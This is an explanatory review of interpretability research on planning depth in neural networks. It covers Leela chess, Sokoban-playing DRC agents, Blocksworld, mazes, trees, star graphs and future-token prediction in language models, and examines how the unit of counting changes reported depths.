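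Whether to count the opponent's replies in Leela's lines depends on the purpose. A measure of how far ahead the network looks should include them, because each reply takes up one ply even when it is forced. A count of the decisions the network has planned for itself should leave them out, which gives three for the longest lines. Neither count gives the number of dependent steps, because the experiments don't show whether the network needs to work out each reply before it can find the next move.

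### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Both studies left out puzzles that Leela gets wrong, since there is no obvious reason to expect a network that fails a puzzle to represent the best line. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* partly addresses this omission. It uses the activations after each layer to find which move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, which the paper calls forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not.

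A search using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. Forgotten puzzles make up about 27% of the two sets combined. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the right line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

The look-ahead still appears to work in these positions. Patching the third move's square has an unusually large effect, as does cutting the link in L12H12. A probe can read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own estimate of who is winning favours the right move over the one it plays.

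The researchers attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The result is persuasive but not conclusive, because on a more general set of puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward attacking moves, so making the network play more aggressively could produce right answers even where it had no hidden solution to recover.

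Despite this finding, the depth figure still holds as a measure of how far ahead the network represents moves, because the network represents the third move even when it plays something else. The figure is weaker as a claim about planning in the sense of Bush and colleagues, who require an agent's plan to influence its actions. In a forgotten puzzle, the plan has some influence, since cutting the link in L12H12 makes the right move even less likely, but not enough to determine the move. The new experiments focus on the third move, so they don't establish how often the network represents a fifth or seventh move but doesn't act on it.

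Measuring depth by counting solved puzzles would give a lower figure for the same network. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which need no look-ahead beyond the third move. A test based on right answers would count every one of them as a failure to look that far. Xu and colleagues counted right answers to get their figure of five to eight steps for language models, so comparing it with Leela's requires caution. Part of any difference could come from how the networks use their plans rather than how far ahead they plan.

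## Steps in Sokoban

The chess figure of seven falls to three if one counts only the network's own future moves. The Sokoban figure of 50 can fall much further if one counts only box pushes, because a player may spend more than half of those steps walking.

### The game

A Sokoban level is a small warehouse with walls, boxes and one target square for each box. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it if the square beyond it is free. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner therefore can't be moved, and if the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved. Because a wrong push near the start can make the level unsolvable, it helps to work out the later pushes before making the first.

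The networks play on a floor of eight by eight squares with four boxes. In Taufeeque and colleagues' training set-up, each move subtracts 0.1 points, putting a box on a target adds 1 and finishing a level adds 10. The network therefore scores higher when it solves levels in fewer moves.

### One solution in four units

Researchers who write Sokoban solvers have long counted steps in several units. Junghanns and Schaeffer (2001), in *Sokoban*, define a move as pushing one box by one square and leave the walking implicit. They note that a program can minimise either the pushes or the player's own movements, and that one solution seldom minimises both. Takes (2008), in *Sokoban*, gives a good reason to leave out the walking, which is that the player can go anywhere in the same enclosed area without changing the puzzle, as long as the boxes stay where they are.

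Other units are even coarser. *Sokoban Optimization*, Faber's specification of the puzzle for solving programs, treats walking to a box and pushing it any distance in one direction as a single action. Junghanns and Schaeffer's program sometimes combines even more into one move, sending a box from the entrance of a target area all the way to its target.

The following solution to a level with four boxes is invented, but it obeys the rules:

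| What the player does | Walking | Pushes | Moves so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pushes box 1 right | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| pushes box 1 up | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| pushes box 2 right | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| pushes box 3 left | 7 | 4 | 33 |
| pushes box 4 right | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| pushes box 4 up | 2 | 4 | 50 |
| Total | 29 | 21 | 50 |

The whole solution takes 50 moves, 21 pushes, 6 straight runs or 4 deliveries, depending on the unit. A network that could foresee the last push before making the first move would therefore have a planning depth of 50, 21, 6 or 4. The first two numbers are above Leela's seven plies, and the last two are below.

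The share of moves spent walking rather than pushing a box varies from level to level. *Takes* supposes, for illustration, that a 200-move solution might contain about 50 pushes. At that rate, 50 moves would contain 12 or 13 pushes.

### The network

Both groups studied DRC(3,3), a network design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC stands for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, and the threes mean the network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It has about 1.3 million weights.

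This network is unusually easy to examine because its activations have the same layout as the board, with each layer keeping 32 numbers for every square. Its training was "model-free", meaning that it learned by trial and error and has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 900,000 levels for about two billion moves. Bush and colleagues trained a separate network of the same design for 250 million moves.

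### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network would plan square by square. For each square of the board, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The answer to each question was up, down, left, right or never, and the researchers could fill in the correct answers only after the game had ended.

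They then trained linear probes to predict these answers from the network's activations. The smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question.

Plain accuracy would be a misleading score here. At the start of the invented solution, the player will push a box off 21 of the 64 squares and never off the other 43. A probe that always answered "never" would be right about 67% of the squares without having found any part of a plan. The researchers therefore used the F1 score. For the answer "up", let *P* be the share of the probe's "up" answers that are right, and *R* the share of true "up" squares that it finds. Then

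F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

With *P* = 0.9 and *R* = 0.6, for example, F1 is 0.72. A probe that never predicts "up" finds none of those squares and scores 0.

The probes on the network's activations scored far higher than baseline probes on the raw board. When each probe also covered the eight surrounding squares, the baseline probes improved a lot, but the network's probes hardly improved. This suggests that the network has already worked out the information about each square and stores it at that square.

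The probe's predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually link up into routes from boxes to targets, although an arrow is sometimes missing. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, several routes grow at the same time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

### Where the 50 comes from

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on harder levels and gave each probe input from all three layers. The probe for box directions reached an F1 of 86.4%, and the one for the player's directions reached 72.3%.

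Reach was measured only on pushes that the network eventually made, by checking how long beforehand the probe already gave the right direction. Fifty steps before the push, the probe was right for at least 90% of these pushes. This percentage can be higher than the probe's F1 score because F1 also falls when the probe predicts a push that never happens.

A step here is any move by the player, including walking. In principle, it also includes pacing. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently because the extra steps give it more time to compute. Making the network wait for as many steps as a circle would have taken removed about 82% of the circles. Most circles begin in the first five steps, which the probe's data leave out, so pacing probably adds little to the 50 steps.

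Only long games can produce this figure. A push at step 30 has no state 50 steps before it, and because the first five steps are left out, only pushes after about step 55 can count. Half of the ordinary training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer. The figure therefore partly reflects how long hard levels take, and it may not be the network's limit.

The reach also doesn't depend on carrying a plan over from move to move. Taufeeque and colleagues trained another network that starts from scratch at every move, and a probe could read 80% of its box moves 50 steps ahead. That network would have a depth of at least 50 at a threshold of 80%, but less than 50 at a threshold of 90%.

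### Arrows without dates

The probe marks each square with the direction of the next push there, if there will be one. It doesn't indicate when the push will happen, so its output is not an ordered list of fifty actions. In the invented solution, the arrow for the last push could appear before the first move and stay unchanged for 49 moves while the player makes the other moves. That would count as a prediction 50 steps ahead, although most of that distance would be time spent waiting for the push.

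The arrows do determine the order of pushes for a single box, since it has to leave one square before it can leave the next. They don't determine how the boxes take turns. In the invented solution, the same 21 arrows fit 24 different orders of delivering the four boxes one after another. If the player may switch boxes after any push, the number of orders is

21! / (6! × 3! × 4! × 8!) ≈ 12 billion,

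where 6, 3, 4 and 8 are the pushes that each box needs. (Many of these orders would fail because one box blocks another.)

Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a complete plan would also need the order of the boxes and the player's route to each of them. They trained a probe to predict which box the player will push next, and it reached an F1 of 74.2%, but it doesn't give the full order.

The network does represent time at least roughly, though. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues read the same network's plan without a probe, by looking at each channel separately. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. Of the 96 channels, they found 20 that represent pushes in a particular direction, 10 that represent the player's own movements and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels.

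Short-term path channels mainly predict moves up to about 10 steps away, and long-term ones mainly predict moves from about 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel, and that push appears in a short-term channel only after the first box has gone through. So the arrows are roughly marked "soon" or "later", which the box-direction probe doesn't report, but these labels are far less detailed than a schedule.

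### How a route grows

Taufeeque and colleagues also found weights that build the routes. The network updates each square from its immediate neighbours using kernels, which are small grids of weights applied in the same way across the board. One set of kernels places a few arrows next to boxes and targets. Other kernels then extend each route by one square, either straight or around a corner. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Negative values at walls and other obstacles stop it from going further.

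The network extends several routes at once, so the longest route sets the number of dependent steps. In the invented solution, box 4 has the longest route, with eight pushes. If that route grew by one square per round from both ends, it would be complete after four rounds, and the three shorter routes would be complete by then too. The plan would reach 50 moves ahead but take only four dependent steps to construct. Four is the minimum for an easy case, since the network might also have to abandon a route or determine which box to push first.

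Because the network has several layers, it can extend a route by more than one square per move. On a 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw routes spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps, which works out to about two squares per step at each end.

"50 steps ahead" does not mean that the network can plan a route of 50 squares. On a 40-by-40-square version of the same level, the activations faded as the route got longer, and the network couldn't extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. After the researchers multiplied certain weights by 1.2, the routes reached further and the network solved the level. It had trained only on small boards, which didn't require stronger weights.

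### Does the network follow the map?

The evidence so far shows that the map exists and how it grows, but not whether the network uses it. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. In one set, these were routes for a box. They edited the activations to mark the squares on the short route "never" and to put an arrow on the first square of the long route, pointing along it. They counted the edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

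This worked in 56% to 81% of cases, depending on the layer. Random edits of similar size worked in about 31% of cases in the first two layers and 4% in the third, so the third layer's result is the most convincing. In a second set of levels, where the player had a choice of two routes, the success rates were 90% to 99%, compared with roughly 30% for random edits.

Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test. They took arbitrary moments from difficult levels and tried to change the direction of a single push or step:

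| What they edited | Success on average | Success at best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| direction of the player | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The "at best" column counts a success if the edit works for any of the three other directions without getting a box obviously stuck. This allowance is sensible because many alternative pushes would make the level unsolvable, and the network often did not make those pushes even after the edit.

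The player's directions seem decisive in one study and almost irrelevant in the other. This is surely partly because Bush and colleagues gave the network two workable routes and repeated the edit along the way, while a single push of a box on a hard level leaves much less freedom. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues added another explanation. The channels for the player's movements matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the tests included both situations. Editing the channels directly raised the success rate to 53.2% for the player and 86.3% for boxes. They attribute the improvement to bypassing the probes, which had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

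All the edits by Taufeeque and colleagues change what the network does next, but they don't show that an arrow 50 steps away affects the present move. The figure of 50 is still supported only by reading the network's internal state. Two experiments from 2025 come closer to showing such an effect. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, so that the network had to rebuild it from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The network evidently relies on its stored map, though this doesn't show how much the most distant arrows contribute.

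When a growing route hits a wall, the negative value at the wall spreads back along the route and weakens it, until another route can take over at an earlier junction. In the second experiment, the researchers prevented this by making the value at the obstacle positive. Among routes that would otherwise have faded, 85.1% survived when the change was made in the long-term channels and 48.9% when it was made in the short-term channels. So an obstacle further along a route can change the plan closer to the box. This is good evidence of look-ahead over a distance that depends on the route rather than on the 50 steps.

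### Does it compare plans?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network scores rival plans and picks the best, but found none. A probe could recover the network's overall estimate of its future points almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares still to visit. Probes on single squares did worse, and the researchers saw no pattern in them that looked like the values of different plans. The network also did not generally need more waiting time on levels where A\*, a standard search program, has to examine more positions. The researchers concluded that the network probably does not search in this sense, but their confidence was low because it might search in a way that their tests would miss.

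Bush and colleagues are more willing to describe the network as searching. In some of their examples, it first plans an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In others, it reassigns boxes to different targets. They call this evidence qualitative and suggestive, which seems fair, because such changes could come from either a network that compares plans or one that keeps repairing a single plan.

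Later work on the channels partly settles the matter. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with two equally good routes for one box, and both appeared in the activations at once. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so a slight advantage for one direction quickly grows until the other disappears. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed. The network can therefore hold two plans at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

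The network seems to favour whichever route forms first, or more strongly, rather than the one with the better result. In one test, the researchers gave it two partly drawn routes to the target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. Normally the route that forms first is also the better one, because a short route takes less time to complete.

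Taufeeque and colleagues think this resembles a value function, an estimate of how good each action is, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. It may meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, which requires an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. It fits poorly with the definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues gave in 2024, because the competition is between directions at a square, not between the predicted outcomes of whole plans. Neither group has shown the network comparing two 50-step futures.

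The evidence is weakest on how the network coordinates its boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the network puts one box on a target, takes it off, puts a second box on the same target, and so on indefinitely, even though each route is fine by itself. Such failures are rare, so the network must usually coordinate its boxes somehow, but they write that they can't yet explain how and when it switches from one box to another. The 50 steps measure distance along this sequence of switches, walks and pushes, while the probe reads a map of separate routes.

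## Actions in Blocksworld and edges in mazes and graphs

Every action in Blocksworld picks up a block or puts one down, with no equivalent of the walking in Sokoban, so its count should be cleaner. However, some researchers count picking up and putting down as two actions and others as one, and this choice alone can double or halve a depth.

### One relocation, two actions

A Blocksworld problem starts with coloured blocks in piles and asks for a different arrangement. The player can hold only one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. In an example from Men and colleagues, white is on gray, gray on red, and red on blue, while black and green stand alone. The goal is to have gray on black and white on the table, with the other blocks where they are. The solution looks like this in three notations:

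| Men and colleagues | Four-action version | One action per relocation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pick up white | unstack white from gray | move white to the table |
| stack white on the table | put down white | |
| pick up gray | unstack gray from red | move gray onto black |
| stack gray on black | stack gray on black | |
| **4 actions** | **4 actions** | **2 actions** |

The four-action version is common in research on language models. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) takes it from the PlanBench benchmark, and *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses it too. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) instead has a model write one command per relocation, such as "Move block B3".

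The longest plans in Men and colleagues' data have six actions, or three relocations. When the model chooses the first action, the sixth is five actions ahead and belongs to the third relocation, two after the current one. The depth of these plans could therefore be reported as six, five, three or two, much as Leela's seven plies can be correctly described in several ways.

### What the Blocksworld probe could read

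Men and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, two language models from 2023 far weaker than current ones. They further trained both on 567 Blocksworld plans and made the task easier by turning each plan into a fill-in-the-blank text. The text already contains "pick-up" or "stack white on-top-of", so the model only has to supply a colour or the word "table". Earlier blanks are filled in with the correct answers before the model reaches later ones. Even with this help, the models completed only 61% and 63% of the six-action plans with six blocks.

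The blanks alternate between which block to take and where to put it, so each counted action is half of a decision to move a block. The sixth blank is the last block's destination. A probe that predicts this destination may not predict which block will go there.

Men and colleagues trained their probes on 320 six-action plans that the model had completed correctly and tested them on another 80. At the first action, the best probe predicted the sixth answer with an accuracy of 0.51, or about 41 of the 80 plans. The standard error is about 0.056, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 0.40 to 0.62.

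The 0.51 is also the highest score among probes at many layers and places in the text, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose ten probes each had a true accuracy of 0.42 and made unrelated errors. The best of them would then score about 0.51 on 80 plans. (The real probes all faced the same 80 plans, so the exaggeration is probably smaller.)

Men and colleagues don't report what guessing would score. A block can go in six places, on one of the five others or on the table, so blind guessing would be right about 17% of the time. A guesser who reads the problem can do much better without knowing the actions in between. In the example above, only black and blue have a block on them in the goal, so the last block must go on black, on blue or on the table. Red is already on blue, which leaves black and the table. Players usually clear blocks away before building, so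 black is the better guess, and it is right.

Six-action plans may leave more candidates, so the same rule might not reach 51% on them. But without a baseline probe on the raw problem text, 51% is weak evidence of a plan that extends to the sixth action.

Men and colleagues also tested whether earlier actions affect later ones. They blocked the model's access to the colours in all previous actions, then restored one action at a time. Restoring the second action alone raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24, which they take as causal proof that the model is not greedy. But even a greedy model needs the blocks' current positions, and the record of the second action helps determine them. So the result shows that the model uses earlier actions, but not that it plans ahead.

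Their conclusion that the models encode "a few short-term future decisions" when planning succeeds is more modest than the number six suggests. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) later probed language models trained on planning problems such as Blocksworld and found information about whether an action is allowed and about some features of the current arrangement. These findings concern the present state of the blocks, so they neither confirm nor correct the 0.51.

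### Mazes: a map without a route

In a maze, one can count the cells on a path, the edges between them or the junctions where the path could have gone another way. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written as text. The input lists which neighbouring cells connect, then gives the start and the target. The network writes the path one cell at a time, so the natural unit is the cell, and each step crosses one edge.

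Linear probes trained on the activations at a single position, the marker that opens the path, could reconstruct the maze before the network had written any of the path. They predicted whether each cell had a wall on each of its four sides. The probes didn't predict which cells the network was about to visit, whereas the Sokoban probes found arrows that mark where boxes will go.

A network can store every wall of a maze without working out a route, so this result gives no planning depth. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) gives none either. It broke the activations down into features and found some that each represent a single connection between two neighbouring cells. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) counts this finding among the evidence that such networks build causal models of the maze. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found an attention head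 that looks mainly at cells one step away from the current one, which would help the network follow a corridor but not choose one.

The networks' mistakes show why it matters whether depth is counted in cells or junctions. On branching mazes, the larger network chose the right first cell 86.7% of the time and the right next cell 99.2% of the time at random later points before the end of the path. On mazes without forks, the smaller network scored 71.5% and 97.3%. The only real decision in a maze without forks, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues note, is which way to set off. The rest is following the corridor, so a path of 20 cells contains only one decision.

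The networks also sometimes produce paths that go through walls. On the branching mazes, 99.2% of the larger network's paths ended at the target, but only 84.0% obeyed the walls. Measuring depth by the length of the paths that reach their target would therefore count some invalid routes.

### Trees: one edge per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, traced how a network finds a route through a tree. Each tree had 16 nodes, branching from a starting node, the root, to end nodes, called leaves, with at most two branches at each node. The network received the tree's edges in random order, along with the root and a target leaf, and had to write the path between them. It had six layers and about 1.2 million weights, and it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

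At a fork, the target could be on either branch, and the edges there don't show which. The network works backwards from the target, which is much easier because every node has only one parent. Its first layer labels each node with its parent's name. The second layer finds the target's parent, the third finds that node's parent, and so on. Because the first layer is used for preparation, a six-layer network can climb five edges before it writes its next step.

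To test this explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues took the output of an attention head in one layer and replaced it with the same head's output on a different tree. The two trees had the same node at the height that this layer should have reached. If the head only identifies that node, the replacement should do no harm. The network kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five edges. This is unusually good evidence for a depth figure, because it supports an account of how the network takes each step. (The analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards.)

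For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these extra stretches of path at positions it no longer uses, such as commas, then joins stretches that overlap. Overwriting the stored stretches had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five and a clear effect beyond that. If joining stretches isn't enough, the network uses a rule of thumb that favours next nodes that aren't leaves.

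Brinkmann and colleagues measure reach in edges. For paths of up to five edges, each edge is also a dependent step, because a layer can't look up a parent until the previous layer has found the child. The two counts differ once the network joins separate stretches of a path. For example, it could build two three-edge stretches in parallel in three steps and join them in a fourth, covering six edges in four dependent steps.

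### Star graphs and skill above chance

Xu and colleagues think a model may be able to solve Blocksworld with shallow rules of thumb, so they wanted a task where that wouldn't work. They chose the star graph, a central node with several arms of equal length. The model gets the edges in random order, with nodes named by random numbers, and has to find the path from the centre to the end of one arm, but it only has to name the first node on that arm.

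Every arm looks the same from the centre, so the model has to work out which first node leads to the target. The easiest way is to start at the target and trace the path back one neighbour at a time. As *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out, the path involves no choice after the first node, so the task contains one decision however long the arms are.

Researchers number the depths differently even in this simple task. Xu and colleagues use *m* for the number of nodes on an arm excluding the centre, which is also the number of edges from the centre to the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), use *l* for the number of nodes including the centre, so a graph with *l* = 5 has *m* = 4. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) follows Bachmann and Nagarajan's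 convention, so its labels are one higher than Xu and colleagues' depths for the same graphs.

The number of edges also differs slightly from the number of look-ups. With two edges, the right answer is the target's only neighbour, which a model can find in a single look-up. Xu and colleagues exclude this case because they think it needs no look-ahead. In general, with *m* edges, a model that traces back from the target needs *m* − 1 look-ups to reach the first node, and a way to know when to stop. Xu and colleagues count *m* sequential steps, so a depth of five edges means four or five dependent steps, depending on the count used.

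Guessing among *k* arms is right 1/*k* of the time, so raw accuracy isn't comparable between graphs. Xu and colleagues convert it to a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

A skill of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two arms but 0.67 with ten. A model can score below 0 if it names nodes that aren't next to the centre.

They then define latent planning capacity, where "latent" means without written reasoning. They test each depth with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms, and a model has the capacity at that depth if its skill is significantly above zero for at least one of these arm counts. The significance level is 10⁻⁵, so a guesser would pass any one test at most once in 100,000 tries. This is a strict standard for showing that a model does better than guessing, but it doesn't require the model to be reliable.

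### Three, five, seven and eight edges

Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it feedback only on the final answer. If it succeeded, they went back to the original model and trained it on graphs one edge deeper. The table gives the greatest depth at which each model succeeded. The last column is based on their published scores but uses a stricter rule, which requires success with all five numbers of arms.

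| Model | At least one number of arms | All five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| small transformer, 1.6 million weights | 3 | none |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 |

The Qwen models are open language models, and the number after the hyphen in each name is the model's number of weights in billions. GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model. Qwen 3-32B was nearly perfect at five edges with four or five arms, but no better than guessing with two, three or ten. Its depth is therefore five if success with one number of arms is enough, and four otherwise.

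Model size helps surprisingly little. Qwen 2.5-7B has more than 4,000 times as many weights as the small transformer but reaches the same depth, although it can handle ten arms and the small one can't. Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers instead of eight didn't help it reach four edges either. In both successful and failed runs, models usually first learn to name any neighbour of the centre, which amounts to guessing. They then either jump to near-perfect answers or stay at that level.

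Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, so they tested it by prompting, with its hidden reasoning switched off. It reached a depth of five edges without examples and seven with three solved examples in the prompt. Since the model was the same in both cases, the two extra edges come from the change in prompt.

The figure also depends partly on the size of the test. Xu and colleagues gave the GPT models 100 problems per type of graph and the other models 2,048. With two arms, a model needs 72% right on 100 problems for a significant result, but only about 55% on 2,048 (calculated from the binomial distribution). GPT-4o, with three examples in the prompt, got 62% right at five edges and two arms. That was not significant, but the same accuracy on 2,048 problems would have been.

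GPT-5.4 without examples has a reported depth of five, but one more right answer would have made it six. At six edges with ten arms, it got 25 of 100 right, and the threshold was 26. It also scored above guessing with each of the other four numbers of arms, and the five results together are extremely unlikely to be due to chance. So it almost certainly has some ability at six edges, though its average skill there was only 0.19.

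The largest figure, eight, comes from testing trained models on longer arms than they had trained on. Qwen 3-32B, trained on arms of at most five edges, stayed above chance up to eight. Xu and colleagues also give eight as the overall limit, although they write at one point that GPT-4o stays above chance four edges beyond its training depth, which would make nine. None of the models they trained directly on six, seven or eight edges did better than guessing. The models could therefore carry out a procedure at depths where they couldn't learn it, so the same language model has at least two planning depths.

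On longer arms, trained models often named a node on the right arm but too far from the centre, and such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models had found the right arm but couldn't complete every step. But a trace that starts at the target is on the right arm from the beginning, so these mistakes mainly show that the model stopped too early, which fits a backward search that runs out of steps. When the small transformer solved graphs with three or more arms, its attention also concentrated on the path back from the target.

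### The same unit with different training

Bachmann and Nagarajan had found no planning in this task. They trained several networks, including GPT-2 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, to write the whole path from centre to target. On new graphs, every network was about as accurate as random guessing among the arms.

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this failure to the way language models normally train. The network is given the correct path so far and predicts the next node. After the first node, it can find each of the others by looking up the only edge that leads onward. It soon learns this shortcut, and then only the first node could teach it to plan. To check this, they started trained networks on a random arm, and nearly all followed it to the end whether or not the target was there.

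The networks did learn the task when they had to write the path backwards, since each node then has only one possible predecessor. They also learned it on some of the easier graphs when training hid the correct path and made them predict all its nodes at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that predicting two tokens at a time leads a small transformer to reason backwards from the target. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), only one of six training methods produced perfect answers on a graph with five arms and *l* = 5, although the networks had the same basic design in each case.

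With next-token training, Xu and colleagues' small transformer reached three edges but failed at four. Many of Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs had *l* = 5, which is also four edges, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues think the earlier work missed the shallow depths at which success is possible. Xu and colleagues' models also had to write only the first node, so they had no later nodes from which to learn the shortcut during training.

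The contrast with Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, is much larger. They trained a six-layer transformer to find the next node on the way to a goal in graphs of up to 41 nodes. They define look-ahead as the number of edges from the start to the goal, or to the end of the longest other path if that is shorter. They use the shorter length because a network can also find the right path by ruling out the others.

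One network trained on problems that covered every look-ahead from 1 to 20 in equal proportions, and it became nearly perfect on all of them. A second trained on look-aheads up to 12 and also managed 13 and 14, but nothing beyond. A third trained on ordinary random graphs, in which the look-ahead is usually 1 or 2, and did badly even at 5. The three networks had the same design and the same number of training problems, so the difference in the depths they reached comes from the mix of problems.

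Xu and colleagues, who cite this work as showing near-perfect planning for at least 15 steps, explain the gap in a similar way. A network trained on both easy and hard problems can learn a short search first and then extend it, whereas one trained only on five-edge problems gets no credit until all its steps are right. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues trained their network on 883 million problems, compared with 100,000 for Xu and colleagues' small transformer. They also used graphs with directed edges and let every position in the network's input draw on every other.

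Xu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence with their small transformer. They taught it to write out the whole path back from the target, then removed the written nodes one at a time until only the answer remained. The network then solved two-armed graphs to a depth of six edges without writing any steps, twice the depth it had reached when trained on final answers alone. The larger models, trained only on the written path, solved graphs to a depth of 20 edges after about 20 training updates, but they write their steps down.

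A network that reaches 20 edges doesn't necessarily take more dependent steps than one that reaches five. Saparov and colleagues found that their network searches from all nodes at once. For each node, it stores the set of nodes reachable from there, and each layer merges these sets. If node 1 reaches node 3 and node 3 reaches node 5, the network can record that node 1 reaches node 5. Each merge can double the distance, from 1 edge to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so five merges are enough for 20 edges. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar result for a constructed transformer, in which each layer beyond the second doubles the look-ahead distance.

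The real network doesn't always merge the largest sets available, but with six layers it can't use more than six rounds of merging. A model that traces back one edge at a time needs four look-ups for an arm of five edges. The first network therefore leads GPT-4o by 20 to 5 when depth is counted in edges, but by at most 6 to 4 when it is counted in dependent steps. The 4 is a guess, because nobody has traced how GPT-4o finds the first node.

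## Tokens in rhyming verse and other text

A language model has to trace a path edge by edge to solve a star graph, but it can plan to end a line of verse on "rabbit" without first working out the words in between. A planned word can therefore be many tokens away even when it was simple to find.

### Reading later tokens from one state

The early studies only tried to decode future tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion weights. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New" and then "York", and the study tested whether its activations at "in" already contain "York". The best method copied those activations into another run of the same model, on a specially trained input, and let the model continue. It recovered later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a table of which token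 usually follows which. The model also received the correct tokens in between, so in the example it only had to get from "New" to "York".

The method worked better on more predictable text. When the model's confidence in its next token was above 90%, the method recovered the token after it in 95% of cases, compared with 26% when confidence was below 30%.

With text that is predictable enough, decoding can produce any planning depth one likes. Suppose a model continues Hanna and Ameisen's series 0, 2, 4, 6 by adding two to the last number, and a probe reads its activations at the 6. The number ten terms later is 26. The probe can learn this from examples, because a 6 always goes with a 26 ten terms later. It would do equally well at a hundred terms, where the number is 206. If depth were the furthest term that a probe can predict, this model would have a depth of at least 100, twice the Sokoban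 network's figure. But all it ever does is add two, and it would write 8, 10 and 12 whether or not 206 was coming. (Counting the commas as tokens would double the figure of 100.)

Hanna and Ameisen studied a less artificial case, in which they gave several models the opening sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal. In some of the models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, but the models wrote the second animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The models therefore made little use of the information the probe had found, though they may have planned the animal elsewhere in the prompt.

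Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two reasons why activations contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. With breadcrumbs, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. To tell these apart, they trained models by a method that never rewards the computation at one token for helping a later token. If such a model does as well as a normal one, pre-caching can't matter much. On ordinary text, they found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but it was no longer negligible in the version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights.

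### Rabbit, habit and green

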